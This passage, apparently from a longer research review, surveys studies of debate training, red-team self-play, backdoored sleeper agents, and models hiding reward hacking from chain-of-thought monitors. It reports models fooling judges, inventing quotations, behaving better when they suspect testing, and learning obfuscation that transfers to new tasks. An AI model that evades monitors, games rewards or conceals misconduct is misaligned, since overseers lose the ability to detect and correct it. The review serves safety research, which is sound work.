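It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the critic adapting. The debate runs used a quarter of the usual learning rate and only half of each batch to train the proposer's solutions, so slower learning may explain some of the delay in reward hacking. Preliminary runs with frozen critics did no better than runs without a critic, which suggests that adaptation mattered. But Kenton and colleagues also cite an experiment that imitated training by selecting the best of several samples. In that experiment, adding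 a critic improved accuracy, while optimising it added little.

Kenton and colleagues looked for cycling by matching proposers and critics from slightly different points in training. Both improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear sign of a cycle. They compared only versions close together in training, so they could have missed an old tactic returning after a longer gap.

### When the critic fools the judge

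In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training by default produces a critic that hacks the judge, unless developers restrict the players. Limits of 50 to 150 words kept the game balanced but left less room to explain a subtle error.

Even with the limits, the critic learned to nitpick and rarely conceded, despite instructions in its prompt to confirm correct solutions. With a weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues describe similar behaviour in concurrent work with smaller models, where the proposer became more accurate while spurious critiques misled the judge.

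Another of their experiments bears on whether truth has an advantage. They trained a critic with correct labels against solutions from a fixed model. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the true verdict, which suggests that getting this judge to accept a flaw was harder than finding it.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the same experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a critic that lies can still serve its purpose, because developers keep only the proposer's first answer, and constant attack forces the proposer to make that answer convincing. But they worry that the critic's hacking, and the limits needed to contain it, could let subtle errors through. They add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try to win, since models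 that were already misaligned could collude.

However, the proposer and critic share weights, so learning to write misleading critiques could also affect the proposer, as with the sneaky prover. The accuracy results are reassuring about maths answers, but Kenton and colleagues leave debate's effect on deception to future work.

### How much depends on the judge

Letting the proposer rebut the critique partly made up for a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited it to fewer than 50 words. With a rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate under this judge as it had been under the normal judge with no rebuttal. The rebuttals relied on capital letters and accusations, so the researchers call this only tentative support for longer debates.

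*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairings, without debate training, on programming and abstract reasoning tasks. Debate improved the judge's classification score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and didn't help in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

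People may gain more from debate than model judges do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue assigned sides of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy brought no improvement. This is some evidence that people can be argued out of false beliefs. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The debaters had not been trained against their judges, so the human result may not hold for debaters that have learned what persuades people.

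## Red-team training through self-play

In red-team training, an attacker model writes part of what a defender model reads and tries to make the defender fail, whereas a debate critic attacks an answer that another model has already written. Developers use red-team training to make the defender more robust, but the attacker is more informative about evasion. It earns reward for getting past an opponent that keeps learning to stop it, so it is in much the same position as a policy trained against an adaptive adversarial overseer.

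### How the two models earn reward

One step in the training of GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacking model, goes like this:

1. The training system picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and one place where the attacker may write, such as a file or a search result.
2. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender a limited number of times and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and a rejected attack earns nothing.
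4. The defender carries on with its task, with the attack in place.
5. The attacker earns reward if it reached its goal, and the defender earns reward if it resisted and finished the task. Both models then update.

The defender has to finish the task because it could otherwise win by refusing to do anything. Other groups deal with this differently. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model plays both roles. The attacker rewrites equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and it also scores when the defender refuses a harmless one. In the Microsoft study *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) train two separate models and make half of the defender's requests harmless.

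Liu and colleagues prove that every response counts as safe at equilibrium, a guarantee much like the one for prover-verifier games. A judge scores each exchange between −1 and 1, where a flat refusal scores 0 and any score of at least 0 counts as safe. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would hold the average below zero by sending prompts like that one. The defender could then raise the average to zero by refusing everything, so the players would not be at equilibrium.

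Real training doesn't reach an exact equilibrium, and "safe" here means safe according to the judge. The judge stays fixed in Self-RedTeam, so both roles could in principle exploit its errors. Liu and colleagues checked for this by training with one judge and scoring with another, and most of the safety gains remained.

### Saved attackers against saved defenders

During self-play, the attacker's success rate is a poor measure of its progress. The rate falls when the defender learns to block the current attack and rises when the attacker finds another. If it is 30% late in training, both models may have improved a lot, or they may be repeating the same attacks and defenses.

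Researchers can test whether training is going in circles or building a general attack skill by saving copies of both models at intervals and playing every saved attacker against every saved defender. If training is going in circles, a late attacker should beat the defender saved at the same point but lose to some older ones. If the attacker is building a general skill, later copies should do better against every defender, including defenders from later in training that they have not yet met.

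OpenAI ran this comparison on tasks where the attacker tries to make a defender break its higher-priority instructions. Later attackers did better against nearly every saved defender, both earlier and later ones. This is good evidence against cycling, and it matches the pessimistic prediction about moving overseers.

This result doesn't quite establish that the attacker learned a general skill. All the defenders came from one training run, so they may share weaknesses. An attacker that only retained every trick it had used would also beat the old defenders, though that wouldn't explain the real attacker's success against later ones.

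Tests outside the training run provide some of the missing evidence. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases on scenarios and goals it had not trained on, while human red-teamers did so in 13%. Some of that lead comes from being able to test attacks on the defender before submitting one. GPT-5.5, GPT-Red's starting model, roughly matched people when it had to propose a single attack and did much better when it could experiment. But GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5 when both had the same number of tries. On ten other tasks involving stolen data, the two models did about equally well on the easy ones, but GPT-Red kept making progress on harder ones where GPT-5.5 stalled.

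GPT-Red had two advantages over the sneaky provers described earlier. It kept its weights throughout training, so it could build on what it had learned, whereas each new prover started again from the original model. OpenAI also trained it with about as much computing power as went into the reinforcement learning of a recent production model.

### One opponent or many

OpenAI also trained attackers against a fixed defender. These attackers did worse against other defenders and were more likely to keep repeating one kind of attack. OpenAI gives no figures for this result, but Self-RedTeam provides some. Liu and colleagues sorted attacks into 35 tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while with self-play no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks.

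But a changing opponent doesn't always prevent this narrowing. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that attackers trained against a fixed GPT-4.1 tended to settle on a few ways of framing a request. Because the defender was fixed, this result doesn't show how much retraining it would help.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the same narrowing while both models were learning. An encoder turned each attack into a vector, and Tava compared the average distance $d_b$ between attacks written for the same request $b$ before training and after $u$ updates:

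$$\mathrm{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

A value of 1 means the attacks are as varied as they were at the start. After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, the values for the three runs were 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, and the attacks had become far more successful.

A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared a retrained defender with a frozen one. Halfway through, attacker diversity had fallen to 0.50 against the frozen defender but only to 0.89 against the retrained one. By the end, the figures were 0.52 and 0.55. Retraining the defender had delayed the loss of diversity but not prevented it. The size of the delay is uncertain because each condition was run only once and the two runs had already diverged before the first defender update.

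| Study | Opponent | What happened to the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One frozen defender | Narrower, and weaker against other defenders |
| OpenAI | One retrained defender | Often settled on a narrow class |
| OpenAI | Many defenders | Became specific to each defender |
| Self-RedTeam | One frozen defender | 86.3% used one tactic |
| Self-RedTeam | One retrained defender | No tactic above 30% |
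| Tava | One frozen defender | Kept 52% of their initial variety |
| Tava | One retrained defender | Kept 55% of their initial variety |

The reward helps explain the narrowing, because nothing in it favoured variety. In Tava's runs, an attack that resembled an earlier success was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than one that resembled an earlier failure. GRPO reinforced successful attacks, so the next batch contained more attacks like them. By the end of the run with a retrained defender, more than 80% of the attacks began with the same four words.

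Retraining should interrupt this loop by making the attacker's usual method fail. Tava's retraining doesn't seem to have done that. Each defender update lasted only about 12 steps, and late in training between 57% and 65% of attacks still succeeded. Training puts little pressure on an attacker to find a new method while its old one works that often. In Self-RedTeam, by contrast, the attacker's success rate fell as the defender improved. The two studies also differ in their algorithms and in whether the attacker reasons before writing, so the defender's strength is only one plausible explanation for the different outcomes.

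If this explanation is right, an overseer that developers retrain on a policy's latest exploits will change the policy's behaviour only if the retraining blocks those exploits. An overseer that is updated regularly but still misses most of them will affect the policy in much the same way as a fixed one.

Training against several opponents at once has a different effect from training against one that changes over time. Suppose attack X works on the first of two defenders 80% of the time and on the second 10% of the time, attack Y does the reverse, and attack Z works on each of them half of the time. Against the first defender alone, an attacker does best with X. If it faces either defender at random and can't tell them apart, Z is the best choice, because it averages 50% while X and Y each average 45%. If it can find out which defender it is facing, it can use X on the first and Y on the second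 and succeed 80% of the time.

GPT-Red could test its attacks to find out which ones worked on the model it faced. In one experiment, OpenAI trained an early version against nine defenders, then tried the attacks found for each one on the other eight. Many didn't work. The attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weakness. All nine defenders were frozen, so the differences between them were enough to produce this behavior, without any defender adapting.

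A developer who rotates several overseers would create a similar choice. If the policy can't tell which one will score an output, training favours general evasion, meaning misconduct that gets past all of them, provided that misconduct increases reward at all. If something in the prompt reveals the overseer, training favours a separate trick for each, and an overseer from outside the set would have a better chance of catching them.

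### Narrow attacks that work on other models

A repetitive attacker can still learn attacks that work on models other than the one it trained against. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, the strongest attacker trained only against GPT-4.1, which never changed, and succeeded on 90% to 91% of the requests in two test sets. Against three models from other developers that were not used in its training, it still succeeded on 82% to 93%.

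So an attacker with only a few methods can still succeed against many models. In this case, the methods presumably exploited weaknesses that all four models share. OpenAI's attackers, which did worse on unfamiliar defenders, may have faced models that had less in common or were more robust. Oversight research therefore needs to measure the variety of a policy's misconduct separately from the number of overseers it gets past, because a single trick that works on every available monitor would be more dangerous than a dozen that each work on one.

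The skill also seems to come more from practice than from willingness to attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested several models stripped of refusal training. These models would attempt any attack, but most succeeded less than half of the time against GPT-4.1, and several less than 15% of the time.

Keeping attacks varied was difficult. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried a bonus for less predictable wording, which made the attacks a little more diverse but cut their success rate from 84% to 73%. The attacker mostly found new phrasings for the same few ideas. A second method stabilised the variety of wording but left the ideas unchanged. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding the attacker directly for using different strategies, as does Tava.

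### What the defenders learned

Self-RedTeam has the cleanest comparison between adaptive and fixed attackers. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with self-play and another only as a defender, against a fixed set of attacks. Both copies also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve their usefulness. The self-play copy was 17.33% more robust by their overall measure.

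The advantage of self-play varied by benchmark. On one benchmark of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded 37% of the time against the self-play model and 51% of the time against the defender-only model. On a second benchmark, of jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, attacks succeeded just over 10% of the time against both. The defender-only model had quickly become almost perfect at resisting its own training attacks, but this did not predict how well it would resist others. Self-play also fell far short of the theoretical guarantee. An adaptive attack spread over several turns of conversation worked 76% of the time on the original model and still worked 66% of the time after self-play.

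Bullwinkel and colleagues' defender, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, improved more when it trained against a stronger attacker. On the first of those benchmarks, the success rate of attacks fell from 86% to 32% after training with an attacker of the same size, and to 21% with one twice as large. Starting with an untrained attacker tended to produce a weaker defender. Nearly all of that attacker's early attacks failed, so the defender had few differences in reward to learn from under GRPO. The defender did less well on the jailbreaks from the internet, which the researchers suspect is because the attacker used a narrow range of attacks.

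An overseer retrained on a policy's misconduct could have the same problem. If the policy keeps cheating in one way, the overseer gets very good at catching that kind of cheating but learns little about other kinds.

OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had already finished its own training, so it did not adapt to GPT-5.6 over a long run of self-play. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and held back the stronger half for testing, along with some datasets and the whole area of coding with tools. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the held-out attacks in every category, and 89% in the best one. It also resisted all but one of the attacks people wrote for a public competition in 2025, and OpenAI attributes the exception to a grading error.

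GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of the model, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which arrive in the user's own message. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks, which arrive in material such as emails and web pages, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and slightly less often against the other two versions.

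These low figures describe GPT-5.6's resistance to the attacker that supplied its training data. They resemble the score a policy gets from the overseer it was trained against, and a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might succeed more often. OpenAI appears to take this possibility seriously, since it ran new rounds of testing on its later model, GPT-6 Astra, with its latest internal attackers.

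The gains also seem to depend on the type of attack. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks, which try to get harmful help from a model, than on planted instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the versions released in ChatGPT that August resisted jailbreaks about as well as their recent predecessors. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI calls its jailbreak test a work in progress and ran it with these versions at their lowest reasoning setting.

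Successive products differ in many ways besides red-team training, and other companies' models have improved too. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks worked within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. A smaller controlled experiment is better evidence for self-play itself. OpenAI trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model, a frozen model that could test its attacks, and one that learned through self-play. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up most robust.

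### A defender with a hidden behaviour

So far, the defender's failures have been ordinary weaknesses. Red-team training may work differently on a model that already misbehaves under conditions the attacker doesn't know about.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave normally except when the prompt contained a particular cue. They then tried to remove the unwanted behaviour with standard safety training, including adversarial training. For this, another model, which was not given the cue, wrote prompts meant to provoke the behaviour, and the researchers trained the behaviour away wherever it appeared.

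The behaviour disappeared on those prompts but persisted when the real cue was present. The training also made some models better at telling the real cue from false ones, because it penalised them for misbehaving when the cue was absent, as they sometimes had before. It penalised only those mistakes, since no training prompt contained the cue. A developer who looked only at the red-team results would have thought the model had become safe.

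The experiment shows that a conditional behaviour can survive adversarial training and become harder to find. It is often taken as evidence that safety training teaches deception, but the researchers put the behaviour into the models themselves, so the experiment does not show that training would create one.

Later work suggests that whether a backdoored behaviour survives safety training depends on its cue. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) used news from after a model's training data ended as the cue. Ordinary training on helpful and harmless answers removed the behaviour fairly well, but worked poorly on behaviours with simpler cues. The difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

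A model could also take its cue from signs that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. The rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests. But the trained model more often reasoned that it was being tested, and when the researchers altered this reasoning, they found that believing it was being tested made the model behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use. The training did not involve an adaptive attacker, and nobody deliberately taught the model to recognise tests.

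### How far attackers resemble ordinary policies

An attacker differs from an ordinary policy most in its rewards. It gets no reward unless it breaks through, so its honest option always has a reward of 0, as it does for a policy facing a task it cannot solve. A better defender lowers the reward for every method the attacker knows, but never makes stopping the better choice. An ordinary policy can get $pR$ by doing the work honestly, so a better overseer may move it toward honesty instead of toward a new trick.

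This also gives GPT-Red more practice in evasion than an ordinary policy gets, because every GPT-Red output is an attempt to get past a defender. If 5% of an ordinary policy's outputs are misconduct, the other 95% give it no such practice. An ordinary policy may still learn to evade, as Wong and colleagues' coding model did.

The attackers also have better information than a policy in ordinary training, which usually receives one number for each finished output. GPT-Red can test several drafts, read the defender's full response and sometimes see the probability the defender gave to each word. The difference would be smaller if the overseer explained its verdicts or if the policy could consult it while working.

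Some differences, by contrast, make defense easier in red-teaming than in oversight. The training environment checks whether an attack succeeded, often with a program, so the defender gets a corrective signal from the attacks that got through. An overseer gets no such signal without separate ground truth. A policy might therefore keep using each new trick successfully for much longer than GPT-Red could.

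A language-model judge is in a similar position to a defender in red-teaming. The judge reads text that the policy wrote, the defender reads text that the attacker wrote, and either may follow instructions in that text. Kenton and colleagues' proposer was not instructed to attack anything, but it learned to impersonate its judge because that raised its score. In this case, ordinary training produced behaviour that would count as an attack in red-teaming.

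Whether an attacker's skill would spread to a model's ordinary work is a separate question. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases and mixed honesty tasks into GPT-Red's training. Self-RedTeam can't keep its attacker separate, because the attacker and defender share the same weights. On Liu and colleagues' benchmarks, this shared model handles harmful requests better than before. But those benchmarks measure how it responds to other people's attacks, not how it would behave when doing its own task under a monitor it had a reason to evade.

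## Does learned evasion carry over to new tasks and overseers?

A policy that learns to evade one overseer on one set of tasks may keep the habit elsewhere. Suppose a coding policy has learned to write programs that pass only the visible tests, with explanations that satisfy one particular judge. Its evasion could transfer in four ways:

- To *new tasks*, if the policy also misleads that judge when it answers medical questions.
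- To *new overseers of the same type*, if a different language model approves the same programs.
- To *another channel*, if the policy's chain of thought also stops revealing the cheating, although the judge never read it. A channel is a place where an overseer can look, such as the final answer, the chain of thought or the activations.
- To *human reviewers*, if a programmer who reads the code approves it too.

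A model that learns to fool one overseer won't necessarily fool another. Bukharin and colleagues' attackers fooled leading reward models with answers that human annotators usually judged worse. Kirchner and colleagues trained sneaky provers only against a small verifier, yet people may have found the provers' errors harder to catch as training went on. Attacks learned in red-team training worked on some unfamiliar models and failed on others.

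### Other judges and other channels

Wong and colleagues found that judges not used in training lost accuracy, which is evidence that evasion transfers to new judges. One of those judges was GLM 5.1, which had held up better than Qwen3-235B as a training judge. Its accuracy still fell by 30% on outputs from policies trained against Qwen, so it wasn't a safe check on them. That estimate comes from only three runs, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 48%. Wong and colleagues add that stronger or better-instructed judges might have held up.

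Using several judges in training doesn't remove the weaknesses they share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained on grade-school maths against an ensemble of evaluating models. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, because the policy had settled on faulty reasoning patterns that most of the evaluators endorsed. All the evaluators were used in training, so the result doesn't measure transfer to a new evaluator.

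A model's answer and reasoning can differ even without training against an overseer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined open-weight reasoning models that received misleading hints. An overseer reading only their answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The reverse, where only the answer mentioned the hint, occurred 0.5% of the time.

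Evasion learned in the reasoning doesn't always carry over to the activations either. In *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, policies trained on a joint task and monitor reward learned to misbehave while producing harmless-looking reasoning. Simple probes on their activations still caught most of the misconduct after the text monitor had failed. These policies weren't rewarded for fooling a probe, unlike some of Wong and colleagues' policies, whose activations shifted.

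### Four datasets with one left out

Mitrani, Bhanji and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks*, tested transfer to new tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on multiple-choice questions that came with extra information. They told the models to ignore this information, but the reward favoured answers that used it.

| Dataset | Extra information | Rewarded answer |
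|---|---|---|
| Revealing score | Incorrect scores from a grader | The one the scores favour |
| Factual sycophancy | What the user believes | The one that agrees with the user |
| Code selection | A narrow set of test cases | A wrong function that passes them |
| World-affecting reward | A benefit to the user | The morally corrupt option that brings it |

Each run trained on three of these datasets, along with 800 ordinary exam questions, and kept the fourth for testing. The researchers left out each dataset in turn and used four random seeds. They also tested every policy on a fifth dataset, in which the user states a false medical belief and agreeing could cause direct harm.

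A language-model overseer subtracted reward for text that revealed the reward hacking. In some runs it read the chain of thought, and in others it read only the summary that the policy wrote for the user afterwards. A policy could have avoided the penalty by not hacking, but it would have lost the task reward that hacking still earned, so obfuscation was the best option by design. The experiment therefore measures how far obfuscation spreads once training favours it, but can't show how often ordinary training would favour it over honest work.

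When the overseer read the reasoning, the policies hacked at near the maximum rate on their training tasks, and the overseer flagged almost none of their reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) had already reported this kind of obfuscation on training tasks. Mitrani and colleagues found that it also appeared on the held-out dataset and the medical questions, where detection again stayed near zero.

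The same thing happened when the overseer read only the summary. In one medical example, the user wanted to treat a burn with essential oils. The policy expressed uncertainty about basic first aid in its reasoning, then chose the user's answer. It had never trained on medical questions, and no overseer had scored the content of its reasoning. The only reward applied directly to the reasoning depended on its length.

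### How far the transfer went

These results fit the definition of general evasion, but the new tasks closely resembled the old ones. The typical size of the effect is also uncertain, because the published graphs for the smaller model show the clearest examples from four runs.

In training, the extra information always appeared between the same pair of tags, so the policy might have learned a rule about the tags. Mitrani and colleagues checked this by rewriting the test questions to give the information in ordinary prose. Obfuscation still transferred, though less strongly. For the larger model with a penalty on its reasoning, it transferred to the held-out datasets code selection and revealing score but not to factual sycophancy, and the results for world-affecting reward diverged.

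None of the tasks required written reasoning. A policy can pick the option with the highest leaked score without working anything out, so leaving the score out of its reasoning doesn't make the task harder. METR (2025) describes Google DeepMind research finding that a model's chain of thought is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. Obfuscation may therefore spread less on harder tasks, though Mitrani and colleagues consider this an open question. In *Large Language Models Can Learn and Generalize Steganographic Chain-of-Thought Under Process Supervision*, McCarthy and colleagues found that evasion of penalised wording could extend to related wording absent from training, even when the task depended on the reasoning.

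Mitrani and colleagues also didn't retrain their overseer on what it missed. A retrained overseer might have caught the obfuscation on the training tasks, or it might have pushed the policy toward a form of obfuscation that generalized further.

### How pressure on outputs reaches the reasoning

Drori and colleagues (2025), whose work Mitrani and colleagues extend, found that penalising only the summary can also obfuscate the reasoning on training tasks. They proposed two explanations, both of which *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls *feedback spillover*.

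The first is *parametric spillover*. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the summary, so an update that makes the summary less likely to mention a hint may also make the reasoning less likely to mention it.

The second, *conditional spillover*, occurs because the output depends on the reasoning before it. If $x$ is the prompt, $z$ the reasoning and $o$ the output, then

$$\log \pi_\theta(z,o \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x,z).$$

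Ordinary reinforcement learning applies the same reward to a model's reasoning and its output, so a penalty for the output also makes the reasoning that led to it less likely. Suppose the summary mentions a hint 80% of the time when the reasoning discussed it and 10% of the time otherwise, and each mention is penalized one point. Reasoning that discusses the hint loses 0.8 points on average, compared with 0.1 for other reasoning. Training therefore makes the reasoning discuss the hint less often, even though no overseer has read it.

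The two explanations suggest different remedies. Developers could use separate models for the reasoning and the output, which prevents parametric spillover. But if the reasoning model shared the output's reward, it would still learn to avoid whatever leads to a penalised output. Alternatively, developers could apply the output penalty only to the output's tokens. The penalty would then no longer train the reasoning directly, but it could still affect the reasoning because the same weights produce both. Mitrani and colleagues' results are consistent with both explanations, so they don't show which remedy would help more.

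### Uninformative reasoning without a monitor

Reasoning can become uninformative even when no overseer penalises anything. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* compared policies trained on a correct reward with policies trained on a flawed one. The flawed rewards favoured answers that exceeded a word limit, judgements that preferred Gemini's answers to equally good ones from Claude, and programs that passed some tests but failed others. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged on average only 18% of the outputs that exploited the flawed reward. On the word-limit task, the model reasoned mainly about how to stay within the limit, but its answer could be three times the permitted length.

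The policies mostly reasoned about the intended task, as stated in the prompt, while their outputs followed the reward. The study therefore had another model look at past outputs and their rewards and describe what the reward seemed to favour. Adding this description to the prompt during training raised the monitorability scores by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

To attribute obfuscation on a new task to the overseer, researchers need to compare against a policy trained on the same task reward without the overseer's penalty. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on the training tasks themselves. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B solved hard maths problems, and a flawed verifier accepted any negative number as correct. The accuracy of a monitor reading the model's reasoning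 dropped sharply under the task reward alone, and dropped further when the policy was also rewarded for satisfying the monitor.

On programming problems, the monitor reward reduced hacking for about the first 400 steps. The policy then resumed hacking, but its reasoning no longer revealed this. A developer who stopped training early would have concluded that the monitor reward worked.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

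Anwar and colleagues tried to prevent this with a reward for reasoning that makes the output easier to predict. It estimates *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output when the prompt is already known. The policy writes $n$ pairs of reasoning and output for each prompt. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability of output $i$ after the reasoning from pair $k$. Apart from an adjustment for length, pair $i$ earns

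$$\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1}+p_{i2}+\cdots+p_{in})/n}.$$

Suppose there are eight pairs of reasoning and output, and one output has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other seven pieces of reasoning. The average probability is 0.2, so the reward is $\log(0.9/0.2)$, or about 1.5. If the reasoning gave no useful information about the output, the output would be equally likely after each of the eight, and the reward would be zero.

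The calculation doesn't use misconduct labels or a monitor's verdict. When added to the task and monitor rewards, it eliminated most hacking on the programming problems and prevented hacking from emerging on the maths problems. On a third task, translating theorems into the proof language Lean, it reduced hacking but didn't stop it.

The reward favours any information about the output, and Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Be Monitored* that some of it may be unrelated to what the monitor is looking for. For example, reasoning that lists a program's variable names makes the program more predictable without revealing whether it cheats. Copying the answer into the reasoning is another possible shortcut. When Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B that its evaluator rewarded predictable answers, 55.1% of its chains of thought contained the answer at least twice, compared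 with 3.8% under an ordinary prompt. A judge classed only about 1% as deliberate attempts to exploit the reward.

Fu and colleagues instead trained models to describe how hints, pressure to underperform and incentives to deceive affected their answers. All three of their training methods generally improved monitorability on twelve tasks from a separate benchmark. But they show that a common way of measuring such gains can overstate them, because a model may give the hinted answer for other reasons. Suppose a model gives that answer 50% of the time with a hint and 20% without it, and a monitor reports the hint's influence in 45% of the hinted answers. The monitor could have caught anywhere from 8% to 75% of the answers the hint caused. In one of their comparisons, a score based on the upper limit rose by 12.45 points while a score based on the lower limit fell by 6.22.

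### Recovering a policy that had learned to obfuscate

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used the same idea to repair policies that had already learned to evade a monitor. They first trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems with a task reward and a monitor reward, and kept the copy that hacked most often. It wrote programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and its reasoning concealed the failure. They then trained it further without either reward, using mutual information and a reward for keeping the required format.

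The new objective concentrates on the least informative reasoning, so a policy can't increase its reward by improving reasoning that is already clear. The full method also limits how much the policy's outputs, given the same reasoning, can differ from the original policy's, but leaves it free to change the reasoning itself. Without that limit, the policy could make its outputs more predictable by giving old phrases new private meanings.

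The researchers tested the policies on 192 new problems. The monitor was a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-7B that read only the reasoning.

| Policy | Outputs that hack | Correct programs | Hacks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recovery | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After recovery, without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| After recovery, full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

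The version without the limit has the highest detection rate and the least hacking. Its undetected misconduct rate is about 5%, compared with 17% for the full method and 85% before recovery. But more than two-thirds of its programs neither hack nor work, so much of the improvement came from replacing hacks with ordinary failures. False alarms are also a serious problem. Only 23% of the outputs the monitor flagged were hacks, compared with 77% under the full method, though this is partly because the full method left more hacks to find.

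Anwar and colleagues tested what had changed by having the original policy write code from the recovered policy's reasoning. It solved 47.6% of the problems, compared with 12.0% when it used its own reasoning and 48.2% for the recovered policy. So the original policy could still turn honest reasoning into correct code, and the monitor pressure had mainly changed the reasoning it wrote. This explains how recovery could raise the number of correct programs without rewarding correctness.

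The reversal was partial, since the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks under the full method. The policy may have kept its ability to obfuscate, as it had kept its ability to work honestly. Dubiński and colleagues' earlier experiments showed that behaviour absent from standard tests can return under particular prompts. Anwar and colleagues leave for future work whether the gains would survive further training or renewed pressure from a monitor, and whether they extend to other monitors and other kinds of misconduct.

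A second case used training on text instead of rewards. Anwar and colleagues reproduced an experiment that trained GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents, first about concealing product defects from customers and then about a monitor that looks for concealment in reasoning. The documents contained no examples of obfuscated reasoning, but the model still denied known defects in 55.6% of its answers to questions about them, and a monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials. After the full recovery method, the model denied defects in 24.5% of answers, with large differences between runs, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. In scenarios where the model was deceptive both before and after recovery, detection rose from 38.6% to 92.6%, so the improvement wasn't just a change in which scenarios produced deception.

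Recovery also carried over to new tasks, but unevenly. In another experiment, a reward for brevity had made GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning harder to monitor. Training with the full method on science questions recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability on closely related science questions, 42.4% on a broad set of exam questions and 23.6% on competition maths.

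## Frontier models and the dispute over training on monitors

Researchers could rerun most of the experiments described so far with one thing changed. Outsiders can't do that with frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, because only the developers can train them. Outsiders can test the finished models, and recent tests suggest that some kinds of monitor catch less than they used to.

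### What the AI Security Institute found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, defines an AI agent's monitorability as how well a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. The institute's figures below come from a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

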